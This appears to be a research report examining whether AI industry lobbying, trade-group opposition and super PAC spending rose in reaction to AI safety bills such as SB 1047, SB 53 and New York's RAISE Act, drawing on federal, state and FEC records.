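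The annual reports to investors that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, called 10-K forms, offer another comparison, because companies do not write them to influence legislation. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of 10-K forms mentioning AI rose from 18.9 percent in 2022 to 34.9 percent in 2023 and 50.6 percent in 2024, or by 85 percent and then 45 percent. Public Citizen's count of AI lobbying clients rose by 95 percent and then 38 percent over the same years. The similarity suggests that much of the growth in AI lobbying was part of a general spread of AI, or at least of the term, through American business.

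From 2020 to 2022, however, the share of annual reports mentioning AI grew by 46 percent, while the number of AI lobbying clients fell from 315 to 304. General business interest in AI is therefore not enough to explain why lobbying rose sharply in 2023. ChatGPT or the new attention from Congress probably contributed.

### An interrupted time-series test

An interrupted time-series test asks whether a trend changes when an event happens. Adding a comparison issue helps to remove changes that affected lobbying in general, such as an election. The comparison should be a technology that companies lobby on for commercial reasons and that AI safety rules do not cover, such as quantum computing. The model could then be:

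log(N) = b0 + b1·T + b2·P + b3·S + b4·A + b5·(A × T) + b6·(A × P) + b7·(A × S) + e

- N is the number of clients that name the issue in a quarter.
- T is the number of the quarter, from 1 for the first quarter of 2020 to 24 for the last quarter of 2025.
- P is 0 before the policy gain and 1 after it.
- S is the number of quarters since the gain, and 0 before it.
- A is 1 for AI and 0 for the comparison issue.
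- b0 to b3 describe the comparison issue: its starting level, its trend, any jump at the time of the gain, and any change in its trend afterwards.
- b4 to b7 measure how far AI differs from the comparison issue on each of those points.
- e is the error, which covers everything the model leaves out.

The most important terms are b6, the additional jump in AI lobbying, and b7, the additional growth in each later quarter. Because the model uses the logarithm of N, a value of 0.1 for b6 means AI lobbying jumped about 10 percent more than lobbying on the comparison issue. The researcher would run the model for losses and deregulatory proposals as well as for gains.

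| Explanation | Result that would favor it |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction to safety's gains | b6 or b7 is clearly positive after gains, but not after losses |
| Commercial growth | b5 is positive, while b6 and b7 are close to zero at every date |
| Government attention of any kind | b6 is positive after any major proposal, including the moratorium on state AI laws |
| An ally in office | b6 or b7 is positive from the first quarter of 2025, but not after earlier gains |
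| Relabelling | b6 is positive for mentions of AI, but not for the same clients' total spending or number of lobbyists |

The choice of date can easily produce a false result. Suppose the researcher tests the effect of Biden's order and starts the post-order period in the first quarter of 2024. AI lobbying was flat until the end of 2022 and climbed steeply from the spring of 2023. A straight line fitted to the years before the order and extended into 2024 would therefore fall well below the actual figures. The researcher would find a large jump after the order, even though most of the 2023 rise came before it. Running the model with every possible quarter as the starting date would reveal the problem, because the best fit would probably be in the spring of 2023. Kerr and colleagues ran a similar check on the date of the visa cut.

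Twenty-four quarters are also very few for a model with eight coefficients. The comparison issue doubles the observations to 48, but they cover the same 24 quarters, and most clients in one quarter also appeared in the previous one. These data can hardly test the effect of SB 53, because Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025, and the one quarter that follows is not enough to estimate a trend. Adding the first three quarters of 2026 would give four quarters after the signing.

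Policy events also come too close together for quarterly data to separate the reaction to one from the reaction to another. The dated gains, near-gains and losses from October 2023 to December 2025 include ten events in only seven quarters. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it in the same quarter, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws in the same month that Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

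A more basic difficulty is that companies may lobby in anticipation of a policy change. The visa cut was unusual because Congress had set its date in laws passed in 1998 and 2000, so companies' lobbying in 2004 could not have determined when it happened. Kerr and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each year and found little response in 2003. AI safety bills, by contrast, pass when they have enough votes, which depends partly on the lobbying itself. A researcher could add terms for the two quarters before each gain, but there is barely enough data to estimate the coefficients already in the model.

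No comparison issue is completely unaffected by AI. Nvidia has reported AI and quantum computing in a single entry, and according to Truthout, Honeywell links AI to its cybersecurity and quantum programs. If AI also brings new clients to quantum lobbying, the model will underestimate the effect on AI lobbying.

Comparing companies instead of issues would avoid some of these problems. In the visa study, companies that relied more on foreign workers responded more strongly once the cap had fallen, after allowing for fixed differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. A company with 10 percent more dependence was 0.3 to 0.4 percent more likely to lobby on skilled immigration. Kerr and colleagues repeated the test for the 20 most common lobbying issues. Besides immigration, only product safety gave a significant result, which is about what chance would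 produce.

For AI, the researcher could count a company as dependent if it trains models large enough for SB 53 to apply, and could repeat the test for lobbying on taxes. But few companies train such models, and these companies have also grown unusually fast, so they might have increased their lobbying more than others anyway.

A limited search found no study that has run either kind of test on AI lobbying.

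### Reading the filings

The text of the filings can help where the statistics are weak. A new client's registration is a plausible reaction to a bill that would regulate advanced AI if the client names that bill, but not if it names only the defense budget. LobbyView, a research database of lobbying reports, makes this search easier. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) uses it to count how often two bills appear in the same report under the same issue. Bills that many clients list together are likely to be related, so a researcher could start from a known safety bill and find others like it. A single report is weak evidence that two bills are related, because unrelated bills can appear in the same section.

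A client's lobbying history is also useful evidence, but it can mislead. A newly formed group that registers just after a safety bill appears may well be countermobilizing, but a company with a long lobbying record may be doing the same if it suddenly names that bill, as the visa case shows.

The third check is whether the organization builds AI or uses it, since rules like SB 53 bind developers. Users make up much of the growth. In Tanglis and O'Grady's data for 2025, Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 AI lobbyists, as many as Nvidia, and the medical device maker Medtronic had 30. Hospitals may care a lot about liability for AI diagnoses, but they don't train the models that safety bills cover.

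Not every company that builds AI is a likely opponent of AI safety policy. Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous systems, raised its lobbying spending from $550,000 in 2024 to $910,000 in 2025, according to Truthout. It was seeking defense funding and support for deploying its systems in the Navy and Air Force. A classification of companies therefore needs at least three groups: developers of the largest general models, makers of other AI products, and users of AI.

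*Feeling the Elephant* shows how difficult this is in practice. Cain Hillier, who wrote it while working at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, downloaded federal lobbying reports and tried to sort them by AI issue. One report covered $60,000 that Microsoft paid the firm West Front Strategies for the last quarter of 2024. A single entry combined AI with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the liability of online platforms. The report also had separate sections on antitrust and patents, which his search missed because they didn't mention AI, although both probably mattered to Microsoft's AI business.

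The word "safety" was harder to interpret, because it could mean protecting children from harmful content or preventing AI systems from acting against people's intentions. A large technology company might well lobby on both, so a count of AI filings that mention safety would include a lot of lobbying about social media.

Hillier's search for filings on federal preemption of state AI laws failed almost completely. Preemption is an old legal term that banks and insurers also use, and the question of preempting state AI laws became prominent only in mid-2025. Nearly all the earlier filings he found were about financial institutions. A study of timing that counted them would date a campaign against state AI laws to long before one existed. Requiring "preemption" and "artificial intelligence" to appear in the same entry would remove many of the false matches, but it would also miss companies that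 wrote "federal framework" or "state legislation" instead.

Hillier concludes from the data that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance lobbied consistently on export controls, copyright and safety. This suggests a broad and continuous interest in AI policy more than a reaction to any one bill.

### Finding positions in public comments

Public comments can supply the positions that lobbying reports leave out. When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it a comment, and most agencies post the comments online. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) draws on comments from 40 such proceedings on AI at ten agencies. The researchers cut the initial 13,698 comments to 2,664 by removing very short comments, mass mailings and unusable files. They then sorted the commenters into individuals,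 civil society groups, trade associations, businesses, universities and governments.

They studied the evidence that commenters cite and found that businesses offered less of it than other groups in comments of the same length. To study opposition, a researcher would also have to judge what position each commenter took. Tran and colleagues cite a precedent in work by Hemmerich and others, which compared supporters and opponents of tobacco rules through their comments to the Food and Drug Administration.

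A researcher would match commenters' names to those of lobbying clients. Two people would then separately mark whether each matched comment supports binding rules on advanced AI, opposes them or does neither, and discuss any disagreements. The researcher could attach each client's position to its lobbying reports from around the date of its comment. If most of the clients that first reported lobbying on AI in mid-2023 had no view on safety rules, countermobilization could explain only a small part of that year's jump.

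Positions can change, so researchers should not use an organization's 2025 comment to classify its 2023 report. An organization may also support testing requirements in one proceeding and oppose reporting requirements in another. Many of the 1,024 clients in Public Citizen's data for 2025 probably never commented on AI.

Trade associations are the hardest to handle, because companies often let an association speak for them. Assigning an association's position to all its members would misclassify some of them. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition but have taken different positions on state safety bills.

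## State lobbying records on AI safety bills

State records can show when opposition to AI safety rules arose more precisely than federal reports can. The bills that came closest to binding the largest AI developers were state bills. Each had a number and a series of dated votes, and many states require lobbyists to list the bills they work on. In California, nine organizations were on record against SB 1047 just before its first committee vote in April 2024. By mid-June there were 21, while the number of supporters stayed at about 40. None of the 21 was an AI developer, and nearly all were general business or trade associations.

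### What three states require

Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets explains in Inside Climate News' *With States Leading on Climate Policy, New Tools Peer Into Lobbying* that some states do not provide enough detail to find out who lobbied on a particular bill. Filings in California, New York and Colorado name the bill, but the states differ in how often lobbyists report and whether they must state a position.

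| | California | New York | Colorado |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular reports | Every quarter | Every two months from lobbyists, twice a year from clients | Every month |
| Names the bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States support or opposition | No | No | Yes |

Colorado's rules are the best of the three for studying timing. Lobbyists there must state whether a client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill. During the legislative session, they must report a new bill or a new position within 72 hours.

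California's quarterly reports are as imprecise about timing as federal ones. The report for July to September 2024 covers a committee vote on SB 1047, its final passage and Newsom's veto. New York's May–June report covers the weeks before and after the legislature's vote on the RAISE Act.

However, California's legislature publishes positions that the lobbying reports leave out. Before a hearing, committee staff write a bill analysis that lists the organizations for and against the bill. At the hearing, the chair invites other supporters and opponents to give their name, affiliation and position, as in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June hearing on SB 1047. Both sources date a position much better than a quarterly report does.

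The committee lists are incomplete. The Future of Life Institute was on the April list of SB 1047's supporters but not on the June one. It had not turned against the bill, so it probably had no current letter on file with the second committee. An organization's first appearance on a list is therefore better evidence of its position than its later absence.

The main resource for comparing states is *CHORUS*, a dataset of more than 13 million positions that interest groups and individuals took on bills in 17 state legislatures over 25 years. The positions come from lobbying records and testimony. *CHORUS* analyzes them with a layered stochastic block model, a statistical method that groups both organizations and bills by patterns of support and opposition.

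A researcher could use this method to check whether the opponents of an AI bill had already opposed earlier privacy or social media bills together. If so, they would be better described as an existing business coalition than as a new countermovement. The public website opened in March 2024, according to the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society's *New website allows users to track lobbying influence across 17 states* (2024). This was before SB 1047's first hearing and before Colorado passed its AI law, so the original release is more useful as a baseline than as a record of these disputes.

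### The delay built into bill-level records

Lobbyists cannot report opposing a bill before it is introduced, so bill-level records show opposition only after introduction, even from a trade group that has fought every technology regulation for a decade. The fact that organizations opposed SB 1047 only after its introduction in February 2024 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of countermobilization.

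It is more informative to check whether opposition kept growing as the bill advanced and whether it grew faster than support. Neither side can register a position on a bill before it exists, so comparing the two removes some of the delay this builds into the records. Some delay remains because a bill's sponsors can recruit supporters in advance, while opponents may first have to read the text.

Researchers should also look for earlier versions of a bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, published an outline of it in September 2023 as SB 294. A search for SB 1047 would miss objections made to the outline that autumn.

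### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

As of its first hearing, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a very large model could have dangerous capabilities before they trained it, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. Developers had a clear financial reason to oppose the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a first violation could have cost up to 10 percent of what the model cost to develop, excluding labor, and later ones up to 30 percent.

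The votes in the table come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and the last column gives the opposition on record around each date.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote | Opposition on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February | Introduction | – | Chamber of Progress soon afterwards |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | 9 associations |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | |
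| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 | |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8–0 | 19 opposed, 2 opposed unless amended |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | IBM opposed, Google opposed unless amended, Meta had concerns |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | Letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 | OpenAI also opposed |
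| 29 August | Senate, on the amended bill | 30–9 | |
| 29 September | Governor's veto | – | |

Opposition began before the bill had passed any vote. In an article about the bill as introduced, Politico reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. By 29 March, when Senate staff completed their analysis, eight more associations also opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. At that point, AI safety advocates had gained only the attention of officials in California.

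These early opponents did not object to Biden's 2023 executive order in their arguments to the committee. A coalition that included the Association of National Advertisers cited the order's requirement that developers share safety-test results as a reason not to pass a separate state law. The California Chamber of Commerce's news service likewise argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue (CalChamber 2024). Supporting a federal approach may have been a tactic to defeat a state bill, but it fits poorly with the idea that these groups had mobilized to reverse the safety side's first enacted gain.

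The number of listed opponents then more than doubled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists all nine original opponents and twelve new ones. The new opponents first appeared between the analyses of 29 March and 17 June, a period that included three committee votes and the Senate's 32–1 vote. Senate staff wrote four more analyses in that period, so comparing their lists would show whether the new opponents appeared before or after the Senate passed the bill.

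The twelve new names are weaker evidence of countermobilization than their number suggests. Only three mainly represent technology companies: the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and BSA, a software trade group. The others include land title companies, fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for companies that supply traffic barriers. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the committee on behalf of a coalition, and many of these groups probably just added their names to its letter.

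On the other side, the number of full supporters fell from 41 to 39, and two organizations said they would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. Government attention alone should have drawn in both supporters and opponents, so the difference favors the reaction account. But the sponsors had probably done most of their recruiting before April.

Neither the April nor the June list includes any AI developers or related companies, but they began to appear under their own names soon afterwards. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the next committee's analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as expressing concerns. It also found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill or members of associations that were. Some of these companies may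 therefore have opposed it through their trade groups since the spring.

Companies often prefer to oppose rules privately. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) describes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbying against part of the European Union's AI Act while apparently avoiding public opposition to it. A company may therefore start working against a bill long before it first opposes the bill in public.

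The Senate vote and the Assembly committee's changes to the bill are both likely reasons companies came forward in late June. The committee had just removed an exemption for models whose developers could give reasonable assurance that they were not dangerous, and had made outside audits compulsory from 2028. It had also relaxed the shutdown requirement for copies of a model that the developer did not control. Companies could have been reacting to the bill's progress, the audits, or both.

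The campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator is the clearest evidence for countermobilization. Fortune (2024) quotes an open letter, published by early July, in which Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) covers the wider resistance that summer, including letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google. It also reports a letter from Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, who warned that vague language could "kill California tech".

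By June the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so very few start-ups would have had to comply. The investors could still have worried about the open models their start-ups used, or about the value of companies they hoped would grow large. Their public campaign came when the bill had a serious chance of becoming law, as the reaction account predicts.

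#### Positions that changed

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July that it could support the bill with amendments. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) reports that in August lawmakers made several of the changes Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not fully endorse it.

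The same amendments did not end opposition to the bill. Shortly before lawmakers adopted them, a Meta lobbyist had called the bill hard to fix, and OpenAI publicly opposed it afterwards. Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although the August version was milder. Some of that increase could have come from senators who had not voted in May, since total votes rose from 33 to 39.

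#### The money in the third quarter

Lobbying spending in California also jumped in the quarter when the bill passed, but most of the increase cannot be attributed to SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) calculated that all interests spent nearly $168 million lobbying the state between July and September 2024, up from about $131 million in the previous quarter, and both totals were records. Google spent $10.7 million, its highest quarterly total in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024).

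Google was also fighting a bill that would have made technology platforms, including Amazon and Meta, pay news publishers. LAist reports that Google funded two groups that ran television and social media advertisements against journalism bills, and that its payments multiplied the groups' budgets by hundreds. Amazon spent more than $918,000 that quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, and Meta spent nearly $366,000.

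California reports, like federal ones, do not divide a company's spending among bills. A better measure than spending would be how many companies and associations listed SB 1047 in each quarter of 2024, and how many of them were new to lobbying in California.

### SB 53: opposition to the contents of a bill

SB 53 helps separate a bill's progress from how much it would require, because it passed the Senate 37–0 before lawmakers broadened it. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the version Wiener introduced in February 2025 mostly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Lawmakers added to it after a working group that Newsom had set up following his veto of SB 1047 published its recommendations for regulating advanced AI.

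In July the Assembly's privacy committee added mandatory outside audits to the bill and approved it 9–0. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the industry renewed its objections. By early September, lawmakers had removed the audit requirement and limited the bill to the largest companies, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes. They had changed it so much that the committee had to hear it again on 11 September.

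Opponents seem to have cared more about the audits than about the bill's success in the Senate. A unanimous vote for a narrow bill threatened them less than a committee vote for a much stricter one. Comparing the lists of supporters and opponents in the July and September analyses can test this, because organizations that dropped their opposition after lawmakers removed the audits had objected mainly to the audits.

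Transformer also cites a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year. The hiring came after SB 1047 nearly became law, but OpenAI had another important reason to build relationships in California, since it needed the state attorney general's cooperation to restructure as a more conventional company.

Spending figures for 2025 again cover too many bills to show how much groups spent on any one of them. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in the first half of the year. The Computer and Communications Industry Association reported $60,000, and a newer group, the American Innovators Network, $40,000. All four were active on two bills about AI companion chatbots, among many others.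 The first three had also been among the earliest opponents of SB 1047. Much of the opposition in 2025 therefore came from groups that had kept lobbying in Sacramento.

### The RAISE Act: lobbying after a bill passes

Opposition to New York's RAISE Act arose before it passed but became more visible afterwards. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols against catastrophic harm. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, and the American Innovators Network failed to stop the bill in the legislature. Technology groups then pressed Governor Hochul to reject it.

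The American Innovators Network, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, started its New York campaign in June 2025. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) shows that the campaign's targets included the RAISE Act and a bill on disclosing training data. From the start of June to early August, the network spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some of the advertisements gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

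New York's procedure gave opponents a good reason to keep lobbying after the vote, because the governor could take until the end of December to decide and could negotiate changes in return for her signature. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted in June that a large lobbying campaign would follow. In California, Newsom had only about a month to decide on SB 1047. A rise in New York lobbying in the second half of 2025 is therefore partly a result of the bill still awaiting the governor's decision.

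The opposition won major changes. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The final agreement weakened several provisions, including one on reporting incidents. San Francisco Public Press attributes the changes to a multimillion-dollar campaign in both states that began in mid-2025. The law Hochul signed was still a gain for the safety side, but a smaller one than the bill the legislature had passed.

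Other evidence suggests that the industry's lobbying in New York began to grow earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that a few large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy there since 2023, well before lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the act, said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his social media bill two years before. The large companies already had people in Albany who could lobby on a new bill.

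Bloomberg Government reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, which is a reason to doubt that it registered to oppose the New York bill, as the date alone would suggest.

Public statements do not always show a company's position on a bill either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists OpenAI as opposing SB 1047 and supporting federal preemption, but its summer 2025 summary gives no position for OpenAI on the RAISE Act. The institute campaigns for binding rules, so it had good reason to record any opposition it found from OpenAI.

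### Colorado's law is about discrimination

PublicNow (2024) expected SB 1047, if signed, to join Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 as a model for other states. But the Colorado law deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it applies to companies that use automated systems as well as those that develop them. A bank or hospital that wanted the Colorado law weakened therefore did not necessarily oppose rules against severe risks from advanced AI.

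Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. An attempt to narrow it failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The reaction account predicts this kind of sequence after advocates win a law, but this law was mostly a win for consumer and civil rights advocates, so the pushback should not count as opposition to AI safety.

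Colorado's filings could still provide a useful comparison. If a client only monitored the original bill in spring 2024 but lobbied for the delay in 2025, its position would have hardened after the law passed, and the filings would date the change to within days. If the companies that opposed SB 1047 lobbied just as hard in Colorado, a general dislike of AI regulation would explain their behavior better than a specific objection to AI safety policy.

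### Regulated companies and new organizations

Most opponents in these records are either general business associations that take positions on hundreds of bills or companies that a bill would regulate directly. Google's opposition to SB 1047 shows that it disliked a rule that would have applied to it. Google might have opposed an equally expensive privacy rule just as strongly, and it did fight the bill on paying for news.

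Organizations founded after AI safety became a policy issue are better evidence of a countermovement, but only a few appear in the state disputes. IBM and Meta launched one of them, the AI Alliance, in December 2023, within weeks of Biden's executive order on AI. According to a repost of *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, the alliance has lobbied against that order, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. But it also includes universities and runs technical projects on datasets and AI safety, so opposing regulation is only part of its work.

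The American Innovators Network is closer to a campaign organization. It became active in 2025, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked Biden's order. New York and California were considering new safety bills at the time, but strictly speaking, the network did not follow the enactment of a new safety policy. It may have formed because its backers expected more bills like SB 1047, although its work on chatbots and training data suggests that they wanted to lobby for start-ups on all kinds of AI regulation.

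## Super PAC filings and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network that opposes state AI safety laws, started in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and about six weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws. Its main committee had taken in $50 million by mid-September, before any state had enacted a rule against severe risks from advanced AI. The timing therefore fits a reaction to safety legislation that was close to becoming law and to the moratorium's defeat, but not to an enacted state law. The network's spending fits a reaction less well, because nearly four-fifths of its reported election spending supported friendly candidates.

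### What the Federal Election Commission records

A super PAC's first filing is its registration, which the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains line by line. The form gives the date the group first passed $1,000 in contributions or spending for the year and names any affiliated committees. Later filings cover donors and independent expenditures, meaning money spent to urge a vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* gives the deadlines for reporting that spending.

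| Filing | When it is due | What it dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Within 10 days of passing $1,000 | The committee's start |
| Periodic report | Monthly or quarterly in an election year | Each large gift |
| 48-hour report | Two days after spending on a race reaches $10,000 | Advertising up to the 20th day before the vote |
| 24-hour report | One day after spending on a race reaches $1,000 | Advertising after that |

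Registration dates are better evidence of timing for super PACs than for lobbying, because a super PAC can do very little before it passes the $1,000 threshold for registering. The dates still don't show when the donors agreed to pay.

According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, periodic reports must name everyone who gave more than $200. In a year without a federal election, a committee on the quarterly schedule reports only at the end of July and January. Leading the Future received its first $25 million on 22 August 2025 and listed the gift in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which it filed on 30 January, 161 days later. Its backers had announced themselves in August, so the public knew their names but not how much each had given.

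Because spending reports are due much sooner than donor reports, a new committee can advertise in an election before it has to name any donors. The Intercept (2026) describes organizers who exploit this with "pop-up super PACs". Building the Future shows how large the gap between reported spending and reported income can be, whether or not its organizers intended it. The committee, which supports candidates friendly to data centers, was a late addition to Leading the Future's network and began advertising in mid-October 2026. After the election, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that uses FEC data, still listed it with $2.5 million in spending and no income.

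Payments can also be hard to trace. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports a complaint against Leading the Future's two main arms, Think Big and American Mission. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, alleges that each sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations that had registered on the same day, and that this hides the firms that made the advertisements. Even if the complaint is right, the amounts and dates are still usable.

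### How a linked nonprofit keeps donors out of view

A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt advocacy group that may lobby and do some election work, generally without having to name its donors publicly. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, such a group can run "issue ads" about a candidate without reporting them as election spending, as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat". The group reports its total income in a yearly tax return.

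Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, opposes state AI rules and has urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House framework that would preempt them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*. The main super PAC paid out only $11.04 million in 2025, including $10 million to Think Big and American Mission. That left $1.04 million, so by the end of the year the super PAC can't have covered the $10 million preemption campaign that Build American AI announced in November. Build American AI therefore probably had donors of its own, and no FEC filing identifies them.

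Records from television stations can fill part of the gap. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* reports an analysis of filings with the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. Between early September and late October 2026, Build American AI ordered at least $2.5 million of advertisements in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas. The Ohio advertisements praised data centers during a close Senate race but endorsed neither candidate. They are evidence of political spending by the AI industry, but they provide little evidence of opposition to safety rules.

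The safety side uses the same arrangement. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is linked to three super PACs that support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic announced its gifts, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the group also received millions from undisclosed donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the group from using the company's gifts for elections. That restriction is weaker than it seems, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees unrestricted money for campaigns.

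### The launches of 2025

The earliest dates for the main committees fall within a few months of one another.

| Committee | Earliest dated activity | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | First report starts on 15 August 2025 | Raises money for the network |
| American Mission | Probably August 2025 | Supports Republicans |
| Think Big | First report starts on 15 October 2025 | Supports or opposes Democrats |
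| Meta's committees | Announcements from August 2025 | State races |
| Public First network | Launch some months after Leading the Future | Supports candidates who favor safeguards |
| Guardrails Alliance | Spending on 2026 races | Opposes candidates the AI industry backs |

American Mission's registration date is an estimate based on its identification number, which the FEC assigns when it receives a committee's registration. American Mission's number is 578 higher than Leading the Future's, while Think Big's is 7,303 higher. If the FEC issued numbers at a steady rate, American Mission registered within about a week of Leading the Future.

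Leading the Future's founders described it as a response to opponents. Its leaders, the political consultants Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said "a vast force" wanted to slow AI deployment and create a patchwork of regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. They called their network "the counterforce". The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York had just passed the RAISE Act, California was considering SB 53, and Illinois adopted a safety law a year later.

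This is unusually direct testimony of countermobilization, but it doesn't identify what triggered it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The donors may have turned to elections because the Senate struck the moratorium in July, in which case they were reacting to a safety gain, though one that only preserved states' existing powers. They may equally have been continuing a campaign for preemption that they had begun before the vote.

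The committee received $25 million within a week of its first reporting date, which suggests that planning and donor recruitment began earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the group. If planning began before July, the moratorium's defeat could not have prompted it, though the RAISE Act or the narrow failure of SB 1047 still could have. Emails or meeting records from that spring would be better evidence of when planning began than FEC filings.

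Meta's plans fit the idea that opponents of AI safety policy spend where its supporters are active. Meta announced a super PAC for California in late August 2025 and, in September, the American Technology Excellence Project for races in other states. By then the Senate had left states free to regulate AI. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* gives Meta's contribution to the second committee as $45 million. It also gives $65 million for newer committees tied to each party, but the two figures can't safely be added because they may include some of the same money.

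Committees that work only on state races generally report to state authorities, so FEC totals leave out most of their spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found more than $20 million going into state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Both companies also have interests in privacy, children's safety and app stores, which would give them reasons to fund state candidates even if there were no AI safety bills.

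### The Fairshake precedent

AI investors had a model for this kind of campaign in Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent about $200 million supporting candidates from both parties in the 2024 elections, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. It helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors, and Vlasto worked for Fairshake before and while he led Leading the Future, which also copied Fairshake's structure of one affiliate for each party.

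The crypto super PAC Fairshake supports the view that AI companies would have built political operations anyway, since the donors had the money, the consultants and a method that seemed to work. However, crypto companies also faced lawmakers who wanted to regulate them. Fairshake therefore shows that a successful model makes a large response to a threat easier to set up, but not that an industry organizes for elections without a threat.

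Leading the Future launched in August 2025, nine months after Fairshake's success. AI donors could have started in November 2024 if a proven method had been enough, or in January 2025 if an ally in the White House had been enough. They started only after the RAISE Act had passed and the moratorium had failed, which moderately favors the view that they were reacting to those events. The election calendar weakens this evidence, because August 2025 was also a sensible time to begin raising money for primaries in the spring of 2026.

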